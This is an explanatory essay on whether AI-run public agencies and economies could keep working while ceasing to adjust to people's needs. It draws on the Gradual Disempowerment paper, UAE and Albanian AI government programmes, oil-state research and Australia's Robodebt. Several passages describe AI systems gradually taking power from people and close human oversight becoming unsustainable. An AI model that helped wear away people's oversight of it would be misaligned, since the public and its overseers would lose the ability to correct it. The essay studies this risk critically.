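# Could AI-managed institutions stay stable while ceasing to respond to human interests?

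## What it means for an institution to be stable, and to respond

Governments, public agencies and companies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their work. Software answers letters from the public, checks tax returns and compares bids for contracts, and some governments plan to let it make decisions on its own. An AI-managed institution is an organisation in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, whether or not people formally head it. Some researchers fear that such an organisation could keep running, balance its books and recover from breakdowns after it has stopped adjusting to the people it exists to serve. Assessing that fear requires distinguishing stability from responsiveness, which are easy to confuse.

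Economists often use "institution" to mean a lasting rule, such as property law. In ordinary speech it means an organisation with settled roles and procedures, such as a ministry, court, hospital or bank. This second sense is the relevant one when the question is who or what does the work. The roles outlast the people who fill them. A tax office is still the same tax office after every inspector has retired, and in principle it could remain the same after software had replaced them all.

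Stability is an institution's ability to persist and to return to its usual working after a shock, such as a computer failure, a budget cut or a war. The definition is silent on whether the usual working is any good. Responsiveness is the degree to which an institution changes what it does when the needs or wishes of the people it serves change. An institution can have either property without the other:

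| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | A water company that restores supply within hours of a burst main and lays new pipes as a suburb grows | The English seats in the House of Commons before 1832, which stayed where they were while the population moved |
| **Unstable** | A volunteer group that forms after a flood, brings whatever the neighbours ask for, and dissolves when its organisers tire | The government of Zaire in the 1990s: public services decayed, unpaid soldiers looted the cities, and the regime fell to a rebellion in 1997 |

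The House of Commons before 1832 is an example of the case that matters most here, an institution that is stable but unresponsive. The map of English constituencies barely changed between the 1670s and 1832. By the end of that period, Manchester had more than 100,000 inhabitants and no member of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with almost no residents, had two. Parliament still met year after year, passed budgets and financed the wars against Napoleon, so checking only whether it worked would not have revealed how unequal representation had become.

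### The response coefficient

The response coefficient measures responsiveness by dividing the change in what an institution does by the change in what people need or want. A value of 1 means the institution adjusts fully, and 0 means it does not adjust.

Suppose two agencies, one in the north of a country and one in the south, provide home-care visits. People in each region need 100 visits a day and get 100. Then the population ages, and the need in each region rises to 120. The northern agency increases its visits to 116, so its coefficient is 16 divided by 20, or 0.8. The southern agency increases its visits to 101, so its coefficient is 1 divided by 20, or 0.05. A computer failure then wipes out both agencies' schedules, and within a month each is back to the number of visits it provided before the failure. The agencies would score the same on a test of stability, and the southern one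 may even look better run because its costs have hardly risen.

The difference grows with time. If need rises by 20 visits a day each year and the coefficients stay the same, people in each region will need 200 visits a day after five years. The northern agency will provide 180 and the southern agency 105.

The ratio is undefined when need does not change. In a year like that, both agencies deliver their 100 visits, and nobody can tell which of them has lost the capacity to adjust. An institution could therefore become unresponsive well before anyone could tell. The ratio also depends on the period measured, because an agency that takes three years to hire nurses will score badly after one year and well after four. It can exceed 1 if the agency overreacts, or fall below 0 if the agency cuts visits as need rises. Nor does the ratio identify why visits changed. The northern agency's extra visits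 might come from a budget increase unrelated to ageing, in which case its 0.8 would be a coincidence.

More responsiveness is not always better. A court that changed its verdicts to suit public opinion would be very responsive to people's wishes but a bad court. Legislators deliberately insulate judges and central bankers from public opinion, usually on the theory that officials who can ignore people's wishes in the short run serve them better in the long run. That theory justifies insulation only if the institution still adjusts to something people need, such as fair trials or steady prices, and if someone can change its mandate when it stops doing so.

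### Interests, wishes and whose count

The definition of responsiveness mentions both needs and wishes, and they can come apart. An interest is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not the person asks for it. An expressed wish is what the person has actually communicated, through a vote, an application, a complaint or a purchase. Take the southern agency again, and suppose that its application form has become so long that only one of the 20 people who newly need a visit completes it. Applications rise from 100 to 101 and visits rise from 100 to 101. Against expressed wishes the coefficient is a perfect 1. Against need it is still 0.05. (Anyone who tries to measure responsiveness from an agency's own records runs into this difficulty.)

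Neither wishes nor interests are a safe standard alone. Officials who rely on wishes will miss people who cannot ask, such as small children, and people who have given up asking, while those who rely on interests can always claim to know better than the public what is good for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that did most to set out the worry about AI and institutions, uses wishes. It calls a social system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and leaves aside whether the system is ethical or just. The choice of standard makes little difference for food, shelter or the correct payment of a pension, since almost everybody wants what they need, but it matters more where people disagree about what a good life requires.

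People also disagree with each other. A rent tribunal has to disappoint either the tenant or the landlord, and law and politics must settle which of them ought to win, since no definition of responsiveness can. But the tribunal can still respond to both. If its rulings shift when repair costs double for landlords, and shift again when wages fall for tenants, then it gives some weight to each side's situation. It is reasonable to count everyone the institution has a duty to serve, including those who never complain, and to calculate the coefficient for each group separately, because an average can hide large differences between groups. An agency with a coefficient of 0.9 for homeowners and 0.1 for an equal number of tenants has the same average as one with 0.5 for both.

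Separate figures also help distinguish capture from a loss of responsiveness to nearly everyone. In a captured institution, the coefficient falls for most people and stays high for a few, who now get what they want. Much of the debate about AI and power concerns this case. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a case in which a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of people generally. The coefficient would then fall for nearly everyone, possibly without anyone benefiting.

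### Explicit and implicit ties

Why do institutions respond at all? Kulveit and colleagues give two answers. People steer institutions deliberately, and institutions depend on people to function.

An explicit tie is a deliberate means of steering an institution, such as a vote, a complaint, a lawsuit or a purchase. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues list boycotts, strikes, donations, buying goods that fit one's values and preferring to work in some industries over others. An implicit tie draws an institution towards human interests because it needs people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers or customers, and nobody has to intend it. In their example, a person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep up a long chain of supply. The chain serves the drinker because the drinker has money, which comes mainly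 from work that employers need done. The economy relies on people as both consumers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour's share of GDP at around 60% for over a century.

A city bus company has both kinds of tie. The explicit ones are that passengers can complain and voters can replace the councillors who oversee the routes. The company also needs fares, and it needs drivers who live in the city and will leave if conditions get bad enough. If the buses drove themselves and an investment fund paid the company by the kilometre, people could still complain and vote, but the company would earn the same amount whether or not anyone rode.

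Explicit and implicit ties are less separate than their definitions suggest. A strike is an explicit act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect unions to lose leverage once AI offers an alternative. They add that the implicit side is hard to appreciate because no one has ever seen it absent. That is a reasonable explanation for why people overlook this dependence, but it also means no one has measured how much of a modern economy's good behaviour the dependence explains.

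Kulveit and colleagues use these pieces to build the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Competition drives the process, since firms and states that keep people in roles where machines do better fall behind those that do not. As institutions need less human labour and judgement, the implicit ties weaken, and the explicit ties weaken with them. Losses in one area then spread to others, for instance when companies that gain from replacing workers spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion. In this hypothesis, economic disempowerment has two degrees of severity. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that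 looks wealthy, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could end in human extinction.

Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice while it happened, because GDP would grow, technology would advance quickly, and the usual measures would show a healthy economy. In the terms of the table above, the economy would be stable and increasingly unresponsive.

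Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even the cruellest systems of the past relied on people, which left people some influence and caused the systems to collapse eventually if they failed to support basic human needs. If they are right, the table's two properties, stability and responsiveness, are independent by definition but have been linked in practice, because neglecting people made institutions less stable. AI might remove that link. The argument depends on how strong the link ever was, which is a question about the history of taxes, labour and armies. In pre-reform England, it was weak enough for at least some institutions to neglect large numbers of people for a very long time.

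### How far governments have gone

How much of this applies to an office depends on how much the office delegates to AI. In a tax audit, for example, AI advises at the lowest degree of delegation. Software marks the returns that look wrong, and an inspector opens each file and decides. At the next degree, AI decides with human sign-off. Software writes the assessment, and an officer approves it before it goes out. At the highest degree, AI decides alone. Software sends the assessment, and a person looks at it only if the taxpayer objects.

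How closely people review what they sign off on varies widely. An officer who has to approve 400 assessments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In effect, the software decides nearly all of these cases, even though a person formally approves every one. The definition of an AI-managed institution therefore disregards who formally heads it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close human oversight can last, because AI work may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to follow, and because firms that insist on such oversight will lose ground to those that do not.

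In late 2026, the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania stand out for the scale of what they have promised to do with AI. Both have announced plans that go as far as letting AI make decisions alone. So far they have mostly documented AI that advises, and the evidence comes largely from the governments themselves, which have reasons to make their programmes sound advanced.

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without instructions at every step. The purpose, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, was "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed also promised a more responsive government and said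 people come first. But the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the change, which gives them a personal reason to delegate early.

In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, as the Dubai Media Office reported. Two days later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The descriptions in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) are more modest than the April announcement. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent gives staff quicker access to information. The technical support agent has a somewhat larger role, managing IT services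 itself. At the same event the head of ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, said that it had more than 115 AI agents working in areas such as personnel, finance, procurement and auditing, so the use of agents is not confined to ministries.

In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on extending the project to strategy and policy. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes the UAE official Huda Al Hashimi summing up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, its stated aim is to move half of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by" agentic AI. This wording is softer than April's, though the plan itself may not have changed.

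The strategy's other targets are to cut the time that government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and keep at least 90% of the government's AI systems on secure government infrastructure. The southern care agency, with its coefficient of 0.05, could meet all of these targets, delivering its 101 visits faster and with fewer errors, while 19 people still went without. The targets would capture this problem only if officials counted adjustment to need as part of "quality". However, the cabinet also approved Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for what they need in their own language and is due to open to all users of government services in March 2027. If it works, more needs will become expressed wishes, and a caseload like the southern agency's would be harder to overlook.

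Albania made a bolder promise but has moved more slowly. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system named Diella as a cabinet minister to manage and award all public tenders, the contracts that private companies bid for (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption*, 2025). In the spring of 2026 Rama still spoke of handing the entire procurement process to AI, with no people involved in a very high percentage of it (Telegrafi, *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

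The government's own account supports Semanaj. In remarks that appear in Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama said that by mid-May 2026 experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had cleared them, so construction of the new procurement system could begin. In a later speech, online by mid-November, he again described the country as ready to start building. So more than a year after the appointment, the system through which Diella was to handle tenders did not yet exist. According to the agency's summary of that speech, in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step of the process, but humans will still make the decisions. But in the same speech Rama placed the drafting of specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of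 bids under Diella's supervision, and an official who signs at the end may have little left to decide.

Elsewhere, governments seem to use AI in a more piecemeal way. Rama mentioned a workshop with 16 countries that already use some AI in procurement. Walker Winslow-Stephenson noted in *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, that Ukraine and Moldova use AI tools in government systems.

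Winslow-Stephenson's main concern was who can correct Diella. The prime minister's office and executive agencies supervise the system directly, and no body in parliament is responsible for it. One of those agencies, the National Agency for Information Society, developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. Rama has offered one safeguard. According to the Albanian Government's transcript of the spring press conference, anyone with an objection will be able to have the whole process reviewed by hand. This explicit tie could be strong, depending on who carries out the review and whether they can overturn the award.

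## How dependence on taxpayers, workers and soldiers keeps institutions responsive

A government can drop a promise more easily than it can do without people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the administration, and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive to what people want. They argue that because people can withhold their taxes and work, or supply them badly, rulers have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI could supply the same things, in the form of profits to tax, software to run offices, and surveillance and weapons that need few operators. A government with those supplies would lose less by neglecting its citizens, even if it went on holding elections.

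Kulveit and colleagues give governments reasons to adopt AI beyond competition with rival states: it costs less than officials, takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own. They also expect benefits including less crime and better public services. Voters would still choose politicians, but the politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

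The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers came to share power because war was expensive. Once a king's own lands could no longer pay for his army, he had to tax widely, and his subjects could bargain over paying. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to modern states, which had reason to build schools and widen political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated conscripts. The political scientist Margaret Levi added that no ruler can afford to force every payment. Most people pay because they think the government is keeping its side of the bargain and their neighbours are paying too, though the threat of punishment also plays a part.

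Governments do not always give representation to the people they depend on, or at least not soon. The people of Manchester paid taxes on beer, soap and candles for decades without a member of Parliament. When some 60,000 people gathered there in 1819 to demand reform, cavalry charged the crowd, and Manchester did not get its seats for another 13 years.

### The incentive in numbers

A simple model illustrates the last step of the argument. Suppose a government cares only about money and collects 100 units a year, part from citizens' work and the rest from a source that needs almost no workers, such as oil or AI. Schools, clinics and roads make people more productive, so each 1% increase in spending on citizens raises the revenue from their work by 0.5%. The government raises this spending until an extra unit spent brings in exactly one more unit of revenue.

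If 80 of a government's 100 units of revenue come from citizens' work, and spending 1% more on citizens raises that part by 0.5%, the extra spending brings in 0.4 units. Once spending reaches 40 units, another 1% also costs 0.4 units, so the government stops there. If only 10 of the 100 units come from citizens' work, an extra 1% brings in 0.05 units, and the government stops at 5. The first government spends eight times as much on its people as the second, although the two are equally rich.

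The two governments' responses to a new need differ in the same proportion. Suppose a disease spreads, and treating it would keep many people at work, so that 1% more spending now raises revenue by 0.6%. If revenue from citizens stays about the same, the first government increases its spending from 40 to 48, and the second from 5 to 6.

Governments also want support, in the form of votes, cooperation and public order. If an extra 1% of spending wins support that each government values at 0.2 units, then in the original example, before the disease, the first government would spend 60 and the second 25. The second would match the first only if it valued the support at 0.55 units, nearly three times as much. Much of the disagreement about AI and the state is about how much support will be worth. Kulveit and colleagues expect its value to fall along with tax dependence, because a state with advanced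 AI may be able to predict unrest and stop it early.

The model assumes that the new revenue reaches the treasury, but it might not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a possible future in which income shifts from labour to capital, AI accountants make everyone's taxes harder to audit, and revenue declines. A government in that future would still need workers' taxes but would have less to spend on workers.

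### States that live on oil

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded largely by income from a resource such as oil, usually paid by foreign buyers. An oil industry employs few people relative to its revenue, so a government that relies on one resembles the second government in the model. If the dependence argument is right, such governments should answer less to their people.

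Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested a version of this argument with 2,183 yearly observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's previous score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points as a result. Minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This contrast fits the dependence argument, because farming employs far more people for the same value of exports and brings in less government revenue.

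The evidence on taxes themselves is weaker. When Ross added a measure of how much governments relied on taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Taxation could therefore explain part of the link between oil and autocracy, but not most of it. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Ross cited the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had set off revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

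Ross anticipated the main dispute in a footnote, where he reported that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This comparison removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history, that might explain both a reliance on oil and a lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had been unaffected or had benefited.

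Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the money from the developing world's oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and began collecting the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil and gas per person became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With the threshold at $500 per person, they did so at five times the rate. Andersen and Ross also found a harmful effect of oil since about 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time.

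Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. But *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross's 2013 review of the field, concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

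The timing that Andersen and Ross found is the strongest support here for the dependence argument. Countries had been producing oil for decades, but oil became associated with dictatorships failing to become democracies only when their governments started to receive the money. The finding is about dictatorships, though, and the fear about AI also concerns democracies. Democracy scores also measure how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, so they would not change if an elected government slowly stopped adjusting its schools or clinics to what people needed.

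### Does taxing people make them demand more?

Country comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of taxation from the other effects of oil. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested part of this argument with a field experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began a property tax campaign and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods tax collectors would visit. In those neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered owners and asked for the tax on the spot. Elsewhere, owners still had to go to the tax ministry to pay, and almost nobody did.

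The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made people about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. Weigel measured these effects an average of about eight months after the collectors' visits and saw no sign that they were fading.

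People who paid the tax were no more likely to participate than people who did not. Being on the register seemed to matter more, and many people used the unpaid tax to bargain. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This is the kind of leverage Tilly described, though Weigel does not claim that the experiment settles how European states developed. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, whom Weigel cites, thinks that accounts of tax bargaining understate coercion. The experiment also recorded what citizens demanded, but responsiveness depends on whether the government acts on those demands, which a well-attended meeting does not guarantee.

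However, *On Revenues and Accountability* (De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) found that citizens in Ghana and Uganda were about as willing to demand scrutiny of oil revenue and foreign aid as of taxes. In experiments with large, representative groups, about half of the participants were willing to sign petitions and donate money to have spending scrutinised. The researchers suggest two reasons why the source of the money made little difference. Value-added tax (VAT) is included in prices, so people may not notice what they pay, and they may feel that all public money belongs to them anyway.

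Further work supports both explanations. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes people hardly notice, such as VAT, can put much less pressure on governments than direct taxes. In laboratory experiments in Uganda, Lucy Martin found that taking part of what people had earned made them 12% more willing to punish a leader who misused the money, and 30% more willing among those with the most experience of paying tax. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *Owning It* supports the other explanation with experiments in which people who felt they owned public revenue, whatever its source, demanded more accountability for it.

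This makes the AI case less one-sided than the phrase "no taxation without representation" suggests. If governments taxed AI companies instead of wages, people would lose a visible reason to complain, but they might still complain if they regarded the companies' taxes as their own money. Who collects the tax may matter less. *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability* (Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023), a later experiment in Kananga, found that demands on the state were no weaker where local chiefs, rather than state agents, collected the property tax.

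### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier argument to AI in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people earn them money and can affect who stays in power. These two reasons correspond to revenue and support in the model. They use "intelligence curse" to mean that once AI can do most work, powerful organisations lose their incentive to invest in people and stop doing so, and people without wages cannot make up for the lost investment.

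Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its offices and fill its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do the office work and much of the fighting, and it keeps improving. The Intelligence Curse proposes tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. When ordinary countries depend on company taxes to a similar degree, Drago and Laine write, the curse is taking hold. This test is easy to apply, but it would have flagged Norway, one of the best-governed countries in the world.

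In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a University of Oxford discussion paper, Carvalho (2025) reaches similar conclusions but presents them as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to take seriously. Carvalho argues that owners of capital and workers have needed each other throughout history. If AI ends that mutual need, elites will have a reason to dismantle public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income.

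Carvalho adds two mechanisms that could make matters worse. AI companies could grow large enough to punish a whole country by cutting off services it depends on. People who expect machines to outdo them might also stop learning difficult skills. In the model, this would lower the return on schooling, so the government would spend less on it and people would learn even less.

A small elite would capture the resulting society and still get what it wants. That society might not be stable, since Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink dramatically. Carvalho also says that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. This complicates the paper's argument, because it suggests that governments spent on workers at least partly out of fear and not only because they needed their labour.

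### Where the argument might fail

Norway is the hardest case for the rentier theory. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its democracy is healthy. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and an active press before it found oil, and that few states have these advantages. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. If so, many of the countries most able to automate their governments may also avoid the damage, because they are established democracies too. A better reply is that Norway has never been in the position of the model's second government. It gets 30% of its revenue from oil, but still needs its people to provide most of the other 70% and to staff its offices and army.

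Some autocracies have also spent oil money generously. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can withdraw what he has granted, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove that fear.

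The two countries suggest that oil money leaves more to the ruler's judgement, for better or worse. The UAE plans to move half its government services to AI agents. According to Ross, it has at times drawn more than half its revenue from oil, yet it has long provided its citizens with extensive public services. Its government never depended on taxing citizens' work, so AI has less of this dependence to weaken there than in a country that relies on income tax.

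In a democracy, voters could keep electing governments that tax AI companies and spend the money on voters, whether or not anyone needed their labour. Pensioners are evidence that this is possible, since rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they do little paid work and no military service. In the model, a government that cared only about revenue would give them nothing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections would continue but mean less, as laws became too complex for people to follow and governments faced fewer consequences for taking rights away. No case yet exists to test this forecast. Pensioners are an imperfect test too, because the workers, officials and soldiers whom governments still need expect to grow old themselves.

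Another hope is that ordinary people will own shares in AI companies. They would then have money without wages, and firms would still compete for their custom. Share ownership would do less to keep governments responsive. A government can tax dividends whether or not shareholders are healthy or can read, so it gains no revenue by providing clinics or schools. Shareholders also cannot go on strike, and a small holding brings little say over a company. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), Laine's main worry is that society would have less reason to care about people at all, rather than inequality between them. Even comfortable shareholders could end up in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and whether they could defend their income would again depend on how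 much influence their votes had.

### The American labour share in 2026

Workers' share of US economic output is falling, as we would expect if employers were already coming to need people less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines this labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 52.9% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (GDN Online). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the second-quarter figure at 52.8%, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000. The share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9% (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Business Sector*, 2026).

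These figures are evidence against the idea that labour's share is fixed in modern economies, but they are poor evidence that AI caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that the share had already fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, so about ten of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 had gone by then. Much of that decline came before AI could do office work, and GDN Online names weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, if output rises faster.

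In the model, the measure of a government's dependence on its people is the share of public revenue that comes from their work, not the labour share of output. Workers still receive more than half of output, and the federal government still raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. The revenue share could stay high while the labour share shrank, if legislators taxed wages more heavily than profits. It could also fall quickly if they taxed AI companies instead, as many people worried about inequality would like.

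## How complaints and appeals stop changing decisions

A government's need for taxpayers and workers changes over years, but a right of appeal can stop working in a single office while revenue comes in as before. The manual review Edi Rama has promised in Albania could fail in the same way, depending on what happens after someone objects.

### From a wrong decision to a better rule

Before a complaint can change an institution, the person harmed has to notice that something is wrong and report it. Someone in the institution then has to read the complaint and be able to change the rule that did the harm.

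Suppose a city's cameras fine 10,000 drivers a year for parking on a street where a tree hides the sign. Half of the drivers realise that the fine is unfair, and one in five of those complains, but clerks read only half of the 1,000 complaints. If the clerks can only cancel fines, 500 drivers get their money back, 9,500 do not, and the cameras fine another 10,000 the next year. If a clerk can have the tree cut back, one complaint is enough to protect every later driver. The fourth step, fixing the cause, therefore matters more than the number of complaints, and an office that grants every appeal it hears can still leave the fault in place.

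Automation can break any of the four steps. People may not notice an error if the software relies on data they never see, or if it posts the decision to an online account they stopped using years ago. Those who do notice may find that the form has no box for their problem, or that they have to prove their innocence with documents they no longer have. Software can then sort and answer the complaints, so nobody learns how many concern the same fault. A clerk who reads a complaint may be unable to change the program, which a contractor maintains on the orders of a manager who sees only monthly totals.

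All of these failures have also occurred in paper bureaucracies, and other explicit ties between institutions and the public, such as public comments on draft rules, can fail at the same points. Automation adds volume, so an office can issue wrong decisions far faster than the people who receive them can contest them.

### Accountability sinks and the variety of cases

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops feedback from affected people from reaching whatever makes the decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest then arrives to find the room unready. The clerk can offer a voucher but can't provide a room or tell the executive what the cut has done. Davies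 holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. On that view, the guest who shouts at the clerk is blaming someone who can't be accountable for the staff cut, because the clerk has no power to change it.

An accountability sink can be useful. Nobody can bribe a passport officer to waive a fee if the officer has no power to waive it, and Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, wants AI in procurement for much the same reason. A sink does harm when people have no other way to reach someone who can change the rule.

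McCay notes in *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* that Davies's explanation of why organisations build such sinks draws on the work of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to companies and governments. He relied on the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety here means the number of distinct states something can be in. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different treatment.

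Suppose a benefits office's claimants fall into 12 such situations, such as steady wages, seasonal wages, or a job that ended in March. If the office has only three responses, it can treat at most three of the situations correctly, however carefully the staff work. It can add responses, for instance by training staff and giving them discretion, or ask legislators for a simpler benefit with fewer situations to tell apart. The easiest option is to stop recording the differences, but this leaves the claimants' circumstances as varied as before.

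Every large organisation has to discard some information, which Beer called attenuation, since no minister can read every file. Because this is unavoidable, he wanted an alarm that could bypass the managers in between and go from the front line to the top when something was badly wrong. He named it "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. An appeal that reaches the people who write the rules serves as this alarm, and an accountability sink is an organisation where the alarm is not working. Ashby's law is limited as a guide because it does not identify in advance which differences matter, so it is easier to apply after a failure.

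There have been several such failures in automated public administration. Official inquiries, audits and court cases have documented three of them in unusual detail.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method. Software took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system inferred an overpayment, and the government demanded the money unless the person produced other evidence.

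Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software counts A$500 as income in each fortnight when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), she appears to have been overpaid A$200 each time, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. In Beer's terms, the system had the same response for people with steady wages and people with irregular ones, and many welfare recipients have irregular wages.

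The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials had reason to expect this before the system started. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that in 2014 the Department of Human Services, which was to run the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed. In the same year, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it. Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from its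 proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

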